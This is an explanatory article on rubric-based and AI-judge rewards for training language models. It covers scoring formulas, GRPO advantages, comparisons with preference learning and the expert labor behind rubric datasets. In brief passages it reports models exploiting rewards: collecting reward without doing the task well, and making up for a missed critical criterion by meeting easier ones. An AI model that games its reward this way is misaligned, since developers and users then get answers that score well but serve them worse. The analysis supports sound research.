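# Whether rubric and judge rewards bring back dependence on human expert labor

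## How rubric and judge rewards work, and where people enter

Rubric rewards are a method of training large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Each question in the training set has a rubric, a list of criteria, usually weighted, for what a good answer must contain or avoid. The model in training writes an answer, a second language model checks it against the rubric, and training adjusts the first model to earn higher scores. Developers turned to the method in 2025 for subjects such as medicine, law and writing, where no program can check whether an answer is right. Doctors, lawyers and other specialists write many of the rubrics for pay, and language models write many of the others.

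Rubric and judge rewards are used in reinforcement learning. A language model first learns to predict text from a large collection of documents. It then produces answers, each of which receives a numerical score called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Changing the source of the reward hardly affects this procedure, but it greatly changes the human work required.

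### Preference learning

The established way to get a reward for an open-ended answer is to ask people which of two answers to the same prompt is better. People cannot judge every answer during training, so developers fit a reward model to predict which answers people would prefer, and use its score as the reward. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard form of this method, known as RLHF, in three steps: teach a language model to follow instructions, collect human choices and fit a reward model to them, then train the language model to score well with that reward model.

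Each choice records only that answer A beat answer B, not why. A doctor may have rejected B for a wrong dose or for a brusque tone, and only a large number of other choices can reveal which. Wolfe explains in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, a long overview of the field, that developers therefore need a great many comparisons and lose control over the individual standards. The reward model can also pick up accidental patterns in the data, such as annotators' preference for long or neatly formatted answers. When a developer changes its safety policy, the old comparisons still reflect the old policy, so people have to make new ones. Lambert puts the price of one human preference label at about $1 to more than $10, and that of the same label from an AI model at under one cent.

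### Verifiable rewards

Some tasks can be graded without human judgment. A program can compare the answer to a math problem with the correct one, or run tests on a piece of code. The result of such a check, usually 1 or 0, is a verifiable reward. Wolfe credits verifiable rewards with much of the recent progress in reasoning models. A fixed rule is harder to exploit than a reward model, so developers can train for longer before the model being trained finds ways to collect reward without doing the task well.

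People still have to write the problem and its answer, or the tests, which may take expertise. But they do this once, and the check then takes no more effort on the millionth attempt than on the first. The method doesn't work for every task, because comparing strings can't establish that a discharge letter is clear to the patient or that a contract clause protects the client.

### Rubric rewards and the two scoring formulas

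Rubrics come from schools, where teachers use them to mark essays. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubric use with language models, defines a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria, each of which an evaluator can check separately. In training, the evaluator is an AI judge, a language model that scores answers.

An AI judge can also work without a rubric. A developer can ask it to score an answer from 1 to 10 and use the score as the reward, or give it a reference answer, written by an expert or a stronger AI system, and ask how well the new answer compares. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study from the data company Scale AI, compared two rubric-based formulas with both of these baselines.

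In explicit scoring the judge takes the criteria one at a time. Suppose a rubric has k criteria. Criterion number j has a weight wⱼ, and cⱼ equals 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. For a prompt x and an answer ŷ, the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

r(x, ŷ) = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Dividing by the total weight puts a prompt with eight criteria on the same scale as a prompt with twenty.

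In implicit scoring the judge receives the whole rubric at once, with a label for the importance of each criterion, and returns a single mark:

r(x, ŷ) = f(x, ŷ, d₁, …, dₖ)

Here d₁ to dₖ are the labeled criteria and f is the judge. Gunjal and colleagues asked the judge for a whole number from 1 to 10 and rescaled it to between 0 and 1. The rubric only adds text to the judge's prompt, and the instructions are otherwise almost word for word the same as in the baseline without a rubric. Implicit scoring doesn't require the developer to choose numerical weights, and it gave the better results in their experiments, but the score doesn't show how much each criterion counted.

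A verifiable reward fits into the first formula as its smallest case. Set k = 1 and w₁ = 1, and let c₁ be a program that compares the model's answer with the known correct answer y. The fraction collapses to

r(x, ŷ) = match(y, ŷ)

which is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Gunjal and colleagues conclude that rubric rewards generalize verifiable ones. As arithmetic that is plainly true. It does not carry over to reliability, because in the single-criterion case a program computes c₁ and cannot be talked round, while in the general case a language model computes every c and may be wrong about any of them.

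### A medical answer, scored by hand

In one of the study's medical prompts, a 50-year-old man weighing 65 kg has dangerously acidic blood, with a base deficit (a measure of missing alkali) of 40 milliequivalents per liter (mEq/L). The task is to determine how much sodium bicarbonate he should get in the first four hours. The reference answer multiplies base deficit by weight by 0.3 to get 780 mEq, but recommends only about 150 mEq at first because rapid overcorrection is also dangerous. GPT-4o, a language model, wrote a rubric of seven criteria from this reference answer.

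A short answer might read, "Base deficit × weight × 0.3 = 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 mEq. Give about 150 mEq over the first four hours, then measure again." The criterion weights in this example are those Gunjal and colleagues used for explicit scoring in training: 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for a pitfall.

| Criterion (shortened) | Category | Weight | Met? | Points |
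|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the bicarbonate formula | Essential | 1.0 | Yes | 1.0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | Essential | 1.0 | Yes | 1.0 |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | Important | 0.7 | No | 0 |
| Shows the steps to 780 mEq before the adjusted dose | Important | 0.7 | Yes | 0.7 |
| Uses the patient's weight, pH, PCO2 and HCO3 values | Important | 0.7 | No | 0 |
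| Interprets the base deficit as severe acidosis | Optional | 0.3 | No | 0 |
| Avoids the pitfall of leaving out the risk of overcorrection | Pitfall | 0.9 | No | 0 |
| Total | | 5.3 | | 2.7 |

The reward is 2.7 / 5.3, or 0.51. (The released dataset gives the pitfall a weight of −1. For training, the researchers phrased pitfalls positively, so that avoiding one earns points.)

A physician might think 0.51 is too low for an answer with the right dose and arithmetic. A language model, working from someone else's reference answer, determined how such an answer would score when it chose the rubric's criteria and their categories. The 150 mEq figure came from the same process. A specialist who would start with a different dose would fail an essential criterion, even with good reasons for that dose.

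### One training step

Gunjal and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, with an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). For each prompt the model writes 16 different answers. The judge, in their case GPT-4o-mini, scores every one. The algorithm then compares each answer with its own group. In the form Lambert gives, the advantage of an answer is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation:

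Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. The process then repeats with other prompts.

With four answers to the bicarbonate question instead of 16, the average reward is 0.42 and the standard deviation is 0.26.

| Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| "Give about 150 mEq over four hours," with nothing else | 0.19 | −0.91 |
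| Applies the formula, gets 780 mEq and recommends giving all of it | 0.19 | −0.91 |
| The answer scored above | 0.51 | +0.33 |
| The same answer, with a sentence on why a larger first dose risks overcorrection | 0.81 | +1.49 |

The fourth answer gets the strongest push, which seems right. The first two are more troubling. One gives the recommended dose in a single line and the other gives five times as much, yet training discourages both equally because each meets one essential criterion and no others. Under the instructions for writing these rubrics, an answer that lacks an essential point is invalid, but a weighted sum can't enforce that. A judge using implicit scoring could score the overdose lower, and so could a rubric with a heavily weighted criterion against giving the full amount at once. Developers pay clinicians to think of criteria like that.

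If all the answers in a group get the same reward, each has an advantage of zero, and the prompt contributes nothing to training. A rubric is therefore useful only while it separates the current model's better answers from its worse ones.

Training produces too many answers for people to score at a reasonable cost. The medical dataset has about 20,000 prompts, so a single pass with 16 answers per prompt produces about 320,000 answers to score. At one dollar per verdict, the bottom of Lambert's range for a preference label, human scoring would cost $320,000 for that pass, and physicians would cost far more. An AI judge costs under a cent per verdict, or less than $3,200 for the same pass.

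### Where experts can enter

Four places remain at which a developer might pay someone with professional knowledge:

1. writing the criteria of the rubric;
2. writing the reference answers from which a model derives a rubric;
3. grading answers, by choosing between them or marking them;
4. calibrating the AI judge, which means checking its verdicts against human ones and correcting it where they differ.

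The cost depends heavily on how often each kind of work must be repeated. A rubric is written once per prompt and can then score any number of new answers, from this model or the next, so Gunjal and colleagues call rubrics reusable reward functions. Brendan Foody, chief executive of Mercor, a company that hires experts for AI laboratories, makes a similar point in *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, a Conversations with Tyler interview recorded in October 2025. He says that once an expert has supplied a way to measure success, a model can attempt the problem many times and learn from the scores. He also reasons that Mercor can offer poets $150 an hour because what a poet teaches a model once will reach billions of users.

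Writing criteria once per prompt is still a lot of work when there are many prompts. Chen and colleagues report that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for the 5,000 conversations in HealthBench, a test of medical conversations. A developer can reduce this work by using one general list for all prompts. Wolfe points to a precedent in safety training, where the judge applies a single written set of principles, sometimes called a constitution, across a whole domain. A generic list works poorly for medical and scientific questions, because a judge that lacks the correct dose can't use a criterion like "contains correct information" to grade an answer.

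A rubric stops providing a training signal once a model reliably meets every criterion, because its answers all score alike and the advantages fall to zero. Chen and colleagues describe several systems that use language models to replace criteria the model already meets during training. If a developer wants experts to write the replacements, it has to pay for their work again with each stronger model.

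It also matters who writes the rubric. Auriel, in *Auriel's RL Data Pet Peeves Mini-Series*, complains about "Googled rubrics", which an engineer or contractor writes after an afternoon of reading about a profession. Such a rubric checks, for example, that a contract exists and has the expected sections, but misses the judgment calls a practitioner would make in seconds. It still produces a score, and training runs as smoothly as it would with a good rubric.

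Reference answers also have to be written once for each prompt, and they are easier to overlook. Gunjal and colleagues did not have experts write the rubrics for their two training sets. They took questions and reference answers from existing public datasets and used language models to turn each pair into criteria, treating the reference answer as a stand-in for expert supervision. Whether an expert wrote the reference answer depends on the dataset, since some come from stronger AI systems. A developer who downloads such a dataset may be relying on expert labor that somebody else paid for, or on no expert labor at all.

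Grading is the core of preference learning, and the work grows with the number of answers. AI judges are meant to take it over, but human choices can still enter through the rubrics. *JudgmentBench* (2026), which compares rubrics and preferences as ways of assessing quality, lists several projects that learn to write rubrics from preference data and others that use rubrics to generate preference data. OpenAI has described a method called ARGO that learns rubrics from reward models trained on the choices of general users and of experts who know the company's policies better. The standards in such a rubric are written out explicitly, but they come from people picking the answer they liked better.

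Developers have to calibrate each new judge, even if every rubric stays the same, and often have to recalibrate for each new subject. Wolfe lists known failings of AI judges, which may favor longer answers, answers in a certain position or answers they wrote themselves, and which do badly on questions they could not solve. They are also sensitive to the wording of their instructions. Wolfe advises collecting high-quality human labels and adjusting the judge's prompt until its verdicts agree with them. The number of labels need not grow with the number of answers in training, so calibration takes far less human labor than grading.

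### The dispute

People who work on these methods disagree about how to interpret the shift to rubric and judge rewards. Some see rubrics as a scalable replacement for human comparisons. Gunjal and colleagues present them as a transparent alternative to opaque reward models, and had language models write theirs to study the method "without costly human annotation". Scale AI's summary of the study, *Rubrics as Rewards*, makes the same case against preference learning. Wolfe calls rubrics a promising way to bring the scale of verifiable rewards to subjective tasks, and Lambert, in the newsletter Interconnects, describes them as a specialized judge for each prompt "to replace reward models".

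The other side sees rubrics as human judgment bought in a different form. Foody, who sells that judgment, treats rubrics and preference choices as two kinds of data that experts can supply, with preference choices available where taste will not fit into a list. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher who does not sell it, is more critical. His *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) calls the practice of paying specialists for questions, worked answers and training environments "a large-scale reprise of the expert systems era", referring to the 1980s programs into which engineers coded specialists' knowledge by hand. Similarly, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes a supply chain of companies that build environments to train particular skills into models, and doubts that a system close to learning as humans do would need it. Both are writing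 about purchased training material in general, not only rubrics. Neither camp expects people to grade every answer in a training run. They disagree about the work that comes before the run, and above all about whether a rubric good enough to train on still requires an expert's involvement.

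## Formal comparison of rubric rewards with preference learning

Part of this dispute is mathematical. A reward model and a rubric each give the training procedure one number per answer. If the two numbers carried the same information, rubric rewards would be equivalent to preference learning, and the change in what experts do would be superficial.

### Fitting a number to choices

Preference learning usually rests on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Every answer has a score r, and the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

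P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one unit gives 73%, two units 88% and three units 95%. Fitting a reward model means adjusting its scores to make the collected choices as probable as possible, by minimizing the sum of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all pairs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, describes this as logistic regression on reward differences.

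The formula depends only on differences between scores, so choices can't determine their absolute level. Adding 100 to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves all the probabilities unchanged. It doesn't affect training either, because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward. In the weighted rubric score, a criterion that every answer in the group meets likewise has no effect on the advantages.

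The training algorithm uses the reward in the same way regardless of where it came from. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) concedes this about its own method. The algorithm receives only the weighted sum, not a separate signal for each criterion, so the rubric adds structure to the measurement but not to the training.

Both numbers are also unable to represent some patterns of preference. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) examines when the Bradley–Terry formula can represent people's choices. If people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, the formula implies that they prefer A to C 88% of the time. Their actual choices may not fit this pattern. If a panel of physicians prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce its choices, including scores from a weighted rubric, because giving each answer a single number always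 puts the answers in order.

### What a choice reveals about the weights

The difference appears one step earlier, in how the number comes about. Take a rubric with three criteria that weigh 5, 3 and 2.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | met | not met |
| Second | 3 | not met | met |
| Third | 2 | met | met |
| Score | | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Suppose the author had chosen A over B instead of writing a rubric. If the choice contains no error, w₁ + w₃ > w₂ + w₃. The third weight cancels, which leaves only w₁ > w₂. The weights (5, 3, 2) satisfy that condition, but so do (4, 3, 3) and (1, 0, 9).

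Even this small inference assumes that we know the three criteria and which of them each answer meets. A bare choice doesn't include that information. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) state formally that the verdicts on each criterion determine which answer wins, but the winner does not determine the verdicts. Two judges can therefore agree about which answer is better and disagree about why. In the same study, a human annotator and GPT-4o agreed on the better answer in 96% of 50 pairs, but on only 90.9% of the weighted verdicts on single criteria. The researchers had picked pairs in which GPT-4o gave the two answers different scores, which makes agreement on the winner easier.

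More choices help, but even perfect choices would recover only the complete ranking of answers, not the weights. If the author compared every possible pair of answers without error and reported ties, the comparisons would establish that w₁ > w₂ > w₃. They would also establish that w₁ = w₂ + w₃, since an answer that meets only the first criterion ties with one that meets only the other two. But the weights 5, 4 and 1 also satisfy both conditions. Under those weights, answer A would score 0.6 instead of 0.7, and the spacing of rewards affects how strongly GRPO reinforces or discourages each answer.

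The Bradley–Terry model infers the size of a reward gap from how often people disagree about which option is better. If one point on the ten-point rubric corresponds to one unit of r, people would choose A over B 88% of the time under the weights 5, 3 and 2, and 73% of the time under 5, 4 and 1. Telling those rates apart takes dozens of choices on the same pair, while a rubric author can specify the weights by writing down three numbers.

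Those three weights may be poor. An author can type 5, 3 and 2 in a few seconds without checking whether they match the choices he or she would make between real answers. In some rubrics, no expert states any weights. Gunjal and colleagues, for example, used four fixed values.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) makes a related comparison for a single criterion. Let Δ be the gap between two answers on that criterion and Z their combined gap on everything else. A judge who compares the whole answers prefers the first with probability σ(β(Δ + Z)), and a judge who looks only at the criterion prefers it with probability σ(βΔ), where β sets how sharply choices respond to gaps. The information a verdict carries about Δ is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of that verdict, so it is greatest when p is near 1/2.

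With β = 1 and two answers that are equal on the criterion, the narrow comparison has p = 0.5 and p(1 − p) = 0.25. If everything else favors the first answer by three units, the overall comparison has p = 0.95 and p(1 − p) = 0.045, less than a fifth as much. The advantage can reverse when Z cancels Δ, because the overall comparison is then the closer one. But anyone who doesn't already know Z learns only about the sum Δ + Z, not about Δ alone.

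### Reasons the author can't state

The example so far has favored the rubric because it assumed that everything the rubric's author cares about is on the list. Suppose that answer B also has a tone that would keep a frightened patient reading, and that the author would give this quality 4 points but can't name it. The author then values B at 3 + 2 + 4 = 9 points and A at 7, and so prefers B. The rubric still gives A 0.7 and B 0.5, so training on it pushes the model away from the answer the author prefers. A reward model fitted to many such choices could learn to reward the tone without anyone describing it.

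*Chasing the Tail* (2025) presents the narrowness of rubrics as an advantage. Rubric rewards are insensitive to irrelevant features of an answer by design, so they should remain reliable on answers unlike those the developer started from. This is a good argument about padding and decorative formatting, but rubrics are just as insensitive to relevant features that the rubric's author forgot or couldn't phrase, since anything not on the list has zero weight.

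In an example from *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), the prompt asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric's only criterion is that the answer mention limewater turning milky. Two answers meet it and earn full marks. One adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, which the researchers count as a desirable addition, while the other digresses about solubility in acid. Most readers could tell which is better, but the rubric scores them equally. The paper proposes comparing pairs of answers during training and turning the differences into new criteria, which brings back comparison as a way to write the rubric. This should work well for criteria the rubric's author forgot. It helps less with tone, because each new criterion still has to be a sentence that a judge can apply.

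In implicit scoring, the judge reads the whole rubric and returns a single mark. This leaves more room for qualities such as tone, because the judge sees the full answer and may reward them. But the reward then reflects the judge's taste rather than the rubric author's.

### Choices and stated rewards as evidence

The broadest case for treating the two methods as one comes from robotics. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, assume that a person has a reward in mind that nobody can observe directly. Whatever the person does to steer a robot then counts as a choice, and every choice is evidence about the hidden reward. Their model has two ingredients: the set C of options open to the person, and a "grounding" ψ, which links each option to the robot behavior it stands for. The probability of choosing option c is

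P(c | r, C) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′)))

with the sum running over every option c′ in C. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula.

| What the person does | Options | Behavior an option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Compares two motions | The two motions | The motion itself |
| Pushes the robot's arm | Every possible push | The planned path, bent smoothly through the new position |
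| Tells the robot to avoid the rug | Every possible instruction | Any path that obeys the instruction |
| Writes a reward function | Every function the designer might have written | What the robot does in its training environments under that function |

The last row covers rubrics. A designer picks a reward function because it leads to good behavior in the situations they have in mind. Jeon and colleagues argue that outside those situations, the robot should treat the function as evidence of what the designer wanted and remain uncertain about the rest.

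In the bicarbonate example, a clinician who writes no criterion against the overdose has probably not imagined an answer that recommends it. The omission is therefore very weak evidence that the clinician doesn't mind the overdose, but ordinary rubric training treats the omission as indifference.

A learner that treats all feedback as evidence about the reward can also combine different kinds of feedback. After each observation, it updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, multiplying the prior probability of each possible reward by the probability of the observed choice under that reward. If the observations are independent given the reward, their probabilities multiply, so one calculation could include a rubric, forty comparisons and a correction.

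Choices and rubrics are both partial evidence of what people want, and one theory can handle both. But the theory is too broad to show that rubrics are preference learning. Jeon and colleagues apply the same formula to a person who switches off a robot, and even to the state of a room that people have kept tidy, so by that standard learning from a tidy room would be preference learning too.

The theory also does not determine which evidence is worth paying an expert for. Jeon and colleagues show how a learner could choose the most informative type of feedback while accounting for the human time it takes. In their small test environments, demonstrations were best at first, and comparisons were best later, for fine-tuning. This does not establish whether an hour of a cardiologist's time is better spent on criteria or on comparisons. The formula also assumes a single hidden reward, but there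 may be two when physicians write the rubric and ordinary users make the choices. Jeon and colleagues describe combining different people's preferences fairly as an open problem.

### Rubrics learned from choices

In some systems the two methods are joined in practice as well as in theory. Liu, Xu and colleagues, in *OpenRubrics*, produce rubrics from preference data in four steps:

1. They assemble about 35,700 prompts from public datasets, with better and worse answers to each.
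2. A language model reads the prompt, the answers and the label that marks the better one. It then writes criteria that explain the preference: "hard rules" for explicit demands in the prompt, and "principles" for more general qualities.
3. The same model judges the answers again with the rubric in hand. If it now picks the wrong one, the researchers discard the rubric for that pair.
4. They train one model to write such rubrics from the prompt alone, and another to choose between two answers with the help of a rubric.

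One of their prompts is to put the sentence "I was delighted to hear from you" in the negative. The chosen answer is "I was not delighted to hear from you" and the rejected one is "I did not hear from you." From this pair the model derives the rule that the answer must negate the sentence, and the principles that it should keep the original meaning and structure.

The label shows only which answer won, which is at most one bit of information, so it cannot supply the reasons in a rubric of several sentences. A rule that the answer must contain the word "delighted" would fit this label equally well. The language model proposed a more sensible rubric because it already encoded a notion of a good rewrite. The label only ruled out rubrics that led to the wrong winner.

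Many of the labels come from models or programs rather than human choices. For the medical and scientific prompts, Liu and colleagues had several language models write answers and two existing reward models rank them. For one set of instructions, programs checked the answers. Physicians did not choose between the answers used to make the medical rubrics this way, so human preferences affect those rubrics indirectly, through whatever data trained the reward models.

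In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe Rubric-ARM, which trains a rubric writer and a judge in turn after a warm-up on ready-made rubrics. The researchers first hold the writer fixed, store one rubric for each prompt and train the judge with GRPO. The judge earns a point for picking the answer labeled as better, plus a smaller reward for going through the criteria in the required format. They then hold the judge fixed and train the writer, which earns a point when its rubric leads the judge to the labeled answer. They train the judge first in each round because a rubric writer that is still exploring gives noisier training signals. Reversing the order lowered the average score on their tests from 74.8 to 72.4.

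In another example, a prompt opens with a description of armed conflict and then asks whether a thumb war is violent. One answer discusses the horrors of war, and the other explains that a thumb war is a harmless game. A competing judge without a rubric chose the first answer. Rubric-ARM's rubric began with a hard rule that the answer must address thumb wars, and its judge chose the second answer, in agreement with the label.

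Mathematically, the method of Xu and colleagues is preference learning with a written rubric as an intermediate step. The objective is the expected share of labels that the judge reproduces, with no separate term for the rubric's content. They call the rubric a "latent action", meaning that it matters only through its result. The rubrics have no numerical weights, so the method never computes a weighted sum. When the researchers use the system to train another language model online, the judge compares each new answer with a baseline answer from the same model, once in each order, and the reward is the share of the two comparisons that the new answer wins.

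Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, build the same dependence into their definition of a good rubric. They generate 16 rubrics for each pair of answers. The rubric that most strengthens a judge's preference for the answer labeled as better counts as helpful, and the one that most strengthens its preference for the other answer counts as misleading. They then train a model to write helpful rubrics and a judge to reject misleading ones. A criterion that is medically correct but moves the judge toward the other answer would count as misleading.

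In *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe learning a rubric and training a reward model as equivalent, because both look for the parameters of a preference model that best explain the choices. In a Bradley–Terry reward model the parameters are the weights of a neural network, and in their method the parameters are sentences. For each preference pair, a language model proposes a rubric, checks whether it picks the preferred response, and revises it if not. A second procedure then selects a small set of criteria that overlap as little as possible.

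Xie, Huang and colleagues derived rubrics from only 70 preference pairs. With these rubrics, the model Qwen3-8B picked the better answer 80.91% of the time on a standard test, compared with 78.20% for a reward model trained on 26 million pairs. The researchers conclude that the information in human preferences compresses very well. But by their own figures, the rubrics added only 6.54 percentage points, so Qwen3-8B must have reached about 74% without them. Most of what it needed to pick the better answer was already in the model. Developers ordinarily train general-purpose chat models on preference data before anyone uses them as judges, and the count of 70 pairs does not include that data.

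The same is true, to a lesser degree, when an expert writes the rubric and an AI judge applies it. How much preference learning this brings back depends on how precisely the expert writes the criteria. The judge has little freedom in applying a criterion like "recommends about 150 mEq over four hours", but to apply one like "is clear to the patient" it has to use standards it partly learned from other people's choices. In the check by Xie, Zhao and colleagues, the human annotator and GPT-4o disagreed mainly on soft criteria such as completeness, specificity and clarity.

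### Adding the criteria into one number

Some researchers accept that a rubric contains more information than a set of choices, but object that training discards the extra information by adding the criteria into a single score. An answer can meet or miss three criteria in eight ways, but weights of 5, 3 and 2 produce only seven scores, because meeting only the first criterion and meeting only the other two both earn 0.5. Similarly, the recommended dose and the overdose earned equal rewards in the bicarbonate example.

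*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes the general problem as compensation, where a model can make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easier ones. Training to maximize the reward encourages this. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) argues that a flat sum also ignores dependencies between criteria. For instance, an answer might earn points for clearly explaining an incorrect calculation.

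Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, avoid the overall sum with a method called ARL-RR. Unlike Rubric-ARM, which alternates between two models, ARL-RR alternates between groups of criteria. It sorts the criteria of HealthBench, a test of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, into five groups: accuracy, completeness, instruction following, context awareness and communication quality. The researchers group the criteria because individual ones differ from prompt to prompt and can't serve as fixed goals. In each stage of training, the reward is the weighted share of criteria met within only one group, and the next stage uses another group.

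The experiments used 4,000 HealthBench conversations for training and the remaining 1,000 for testing. ARL-RR beat the ordinary weighted sum at all four model sizes, by 0.011 to 0.026 on a 0-to-1 scale. The largest model scored 0.788 with ARL-RR, up from 0.762 with the weighted sum. Training steps also took roughly half as long because the judge had fewer criteria to process.

Lan and colleagues explain the gain with a theorem about variance. An average of several group scores varies less from answer to answer than a single group score does, as long as the groups are not perfectly correlated. Suppose all groups have the same variance σ² and the correlation between any two stays below ρ. With M equally weighted groups,

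variance of the total < σ² · (ρ + (1 − ρ) / M)

For five groups and ρ = 0.5, the total has less than 60% of the variance of a single group. This is consistent with their measurements, in which the variance was 0.10 for the total and between 0.16 and 0.20 for the separate groups. They argue that a smaller spread makes good answers harder to tell from mediocre ones.

The theorem is correct but doubtful as an explanation. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so halving every reward leaves the advantages unchanged, and a smaller spread can't by itself weaken the training signal. The other argument, that completeness can't make up for a wrong answer while the model trains on accuracy alone, is more convincing.

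Avoiding the overall sum also discards the trade-off between groups of criteria, which a rubric's author can state but a single choice can't reveal. ARL-RR divides each group's score by that group's total weight, so the weights matter only within a group. If the first criterion of the example is in one group and the other two are in another, the author could raise the first weight from 5 to 50 without changing the rewards in either stage. The balance between accuracy and communication then depends on how long the model trains on each. When Lan and colleagues let a search procedure pick the next group, it ended up using all five equally often, but nobody asked the physicians whether the five deserve equal time.

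A related method, in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (2026), uses all the groups at once. It compares the answers within each group of criteria, converts the differences to a common scale, then averages across groups. This stops a group with many heavily weighted criteria from dominating. In the example, if A and B were the only answers, A would get +1 for the first group and −1 for the second, and B would get the reverse. The two answers would tie, although the rubric author's weights put A clearly ahead.

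### Where the equivalence holds and where it fails

Rubric rewards and preference learning are equivalent for the training algorithm, because it receives only a number and can't recover how that number was produced. When rubrics are learned from preference pairs, the two methods have more in common, because the preferences determine which rubrics are kept. These rubrics are easier to inspect and correct than a neural network's weights, but they are selected using the same labels. OpenRubrics and Rubric-ARM are therefore preference learning, even though they produce written rubrics.

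The equivalence fails when an expert writes the rubric from their own knowledge. The weights 5, 3 and 2 determine how any two answers compare on those criteria, but even a complete set of error-free choices isn't enough to recover the weights. But the expert's choices can reflect a tone or a judgment that no criterion mentions. Writing a rubric and choosing between answers are therefore different kinds of expert work, and neither can fully replace the other. The scoring formula is the same whether a cardiologist or GPT-4o wrote the criteria, so mathematics alone can't establish how much expert labor went into a rubric reward.

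## Published records of the expert work behind rubric datasets

Companies that release human-written rubrics usually describe how people wrote them. These descriptions, for six datasets, give an idea of how much expert time a rubric takes. The datasets are intended mainly as benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models), but developers can also train on any parts that are public.

### Six datasets and their authors

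HealthBench, which OpenAI built, is the largest. Its 262 physicians wrote an average of 185 criteria each.

The other five cover different kinds of work. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) presents legal and financial questions collected by Scale AI. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), also from Scale AI, is for grading the long reports that AI research agents compile from many web pages. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), from Meta, tests whether models follow complicated instructions, using rubrics from the data vendor Surge. *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025), from NVIDIA, has tasks in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting, obtained through a vendor the paper doesn't name. *The AI Productivity Index* (Bencheck, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025) describes the extended version of APEX, a set Mercor built for investment banking, consulting,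 corporate law and primary care medicine.

| Dataset | Contributors | Tasks | Criteria | Criteria per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 262 | 5,000 | 48,562 | About 11 in the part used for training |
| PRBench | 182 | 1,100 | 19,356 | 10 to 30 |
| AdvancedIF | – | 1,645 | About 12,400 | Up to 20 |
| APEX, extended | 137 | 400 | About 5,900 | 15 on average |
| ResearchRubrics | – | 101 | 2,593 | 20 to 43 |
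| ProfBench | 38 | 80 | 2,448 | 15 to 59 |

A dash means that the paper's account of data collection gives no figure. The criteria totals for AdvancedIF and APEX are the published averages multiplied by the number of tasks. For the five smaller sets, the papers also disclose some of the working conditions:

| Dataset | Background of contributors | Their countries | Hours | Pay | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
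| PRBench | Law degree; for finance, a master's degree, CFA or at least six years' experience | – | – | – | A second expert edits, software checks the form, and an independent expert votes on each criterion |
| AdvancedIF | – | – | – | – | Several rounds of human review |
| APEX, extended | More than seven years' experience on average | – | – | – | A reviewer approves the prompt, then the rubric |
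| ResearchRubrics | Strong STEM background | – | Over 2,800 in total | – | A second person revises with the author, and a third makes final changes |
| ProfBench | PhD, MBA or related degree, with professional experience | 8 | 10 to 20 per task | Often above full-time hourly pay in the field; no figure | A reviewer approves the prompt, the rubric and the grading |

PRBench's questions concern 114 countries, but that figure does not describe where its lawyers and financiers come from. Of the five datasets, only ProfBench reports where its contributors live, and 31 of the 38 were in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada or Australia.

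The datasets also differ in whom they count as an expert. PRBench required a law degree for legal questions. ResearchRubrics defines an expert as someone with a strong STEM background who is skilled at designing and evaluating tasks, and states that this doesn't mean a specialist in each prompt's subject. Its contributors worked only on topics they knew, but those topics included historical analysis and creative writing. AdvancedIF calls its rubric writers experts without naming a qualification, and checking whether a model kept to a word limit probably doesn't require one. If expert labor means paid work by people with professional or academic knowledge of the subject, PRBench, ProfBench, APEX and HealthBench clearly used it. ResearchRubrics used some, and AdvancedIF may have used very little.

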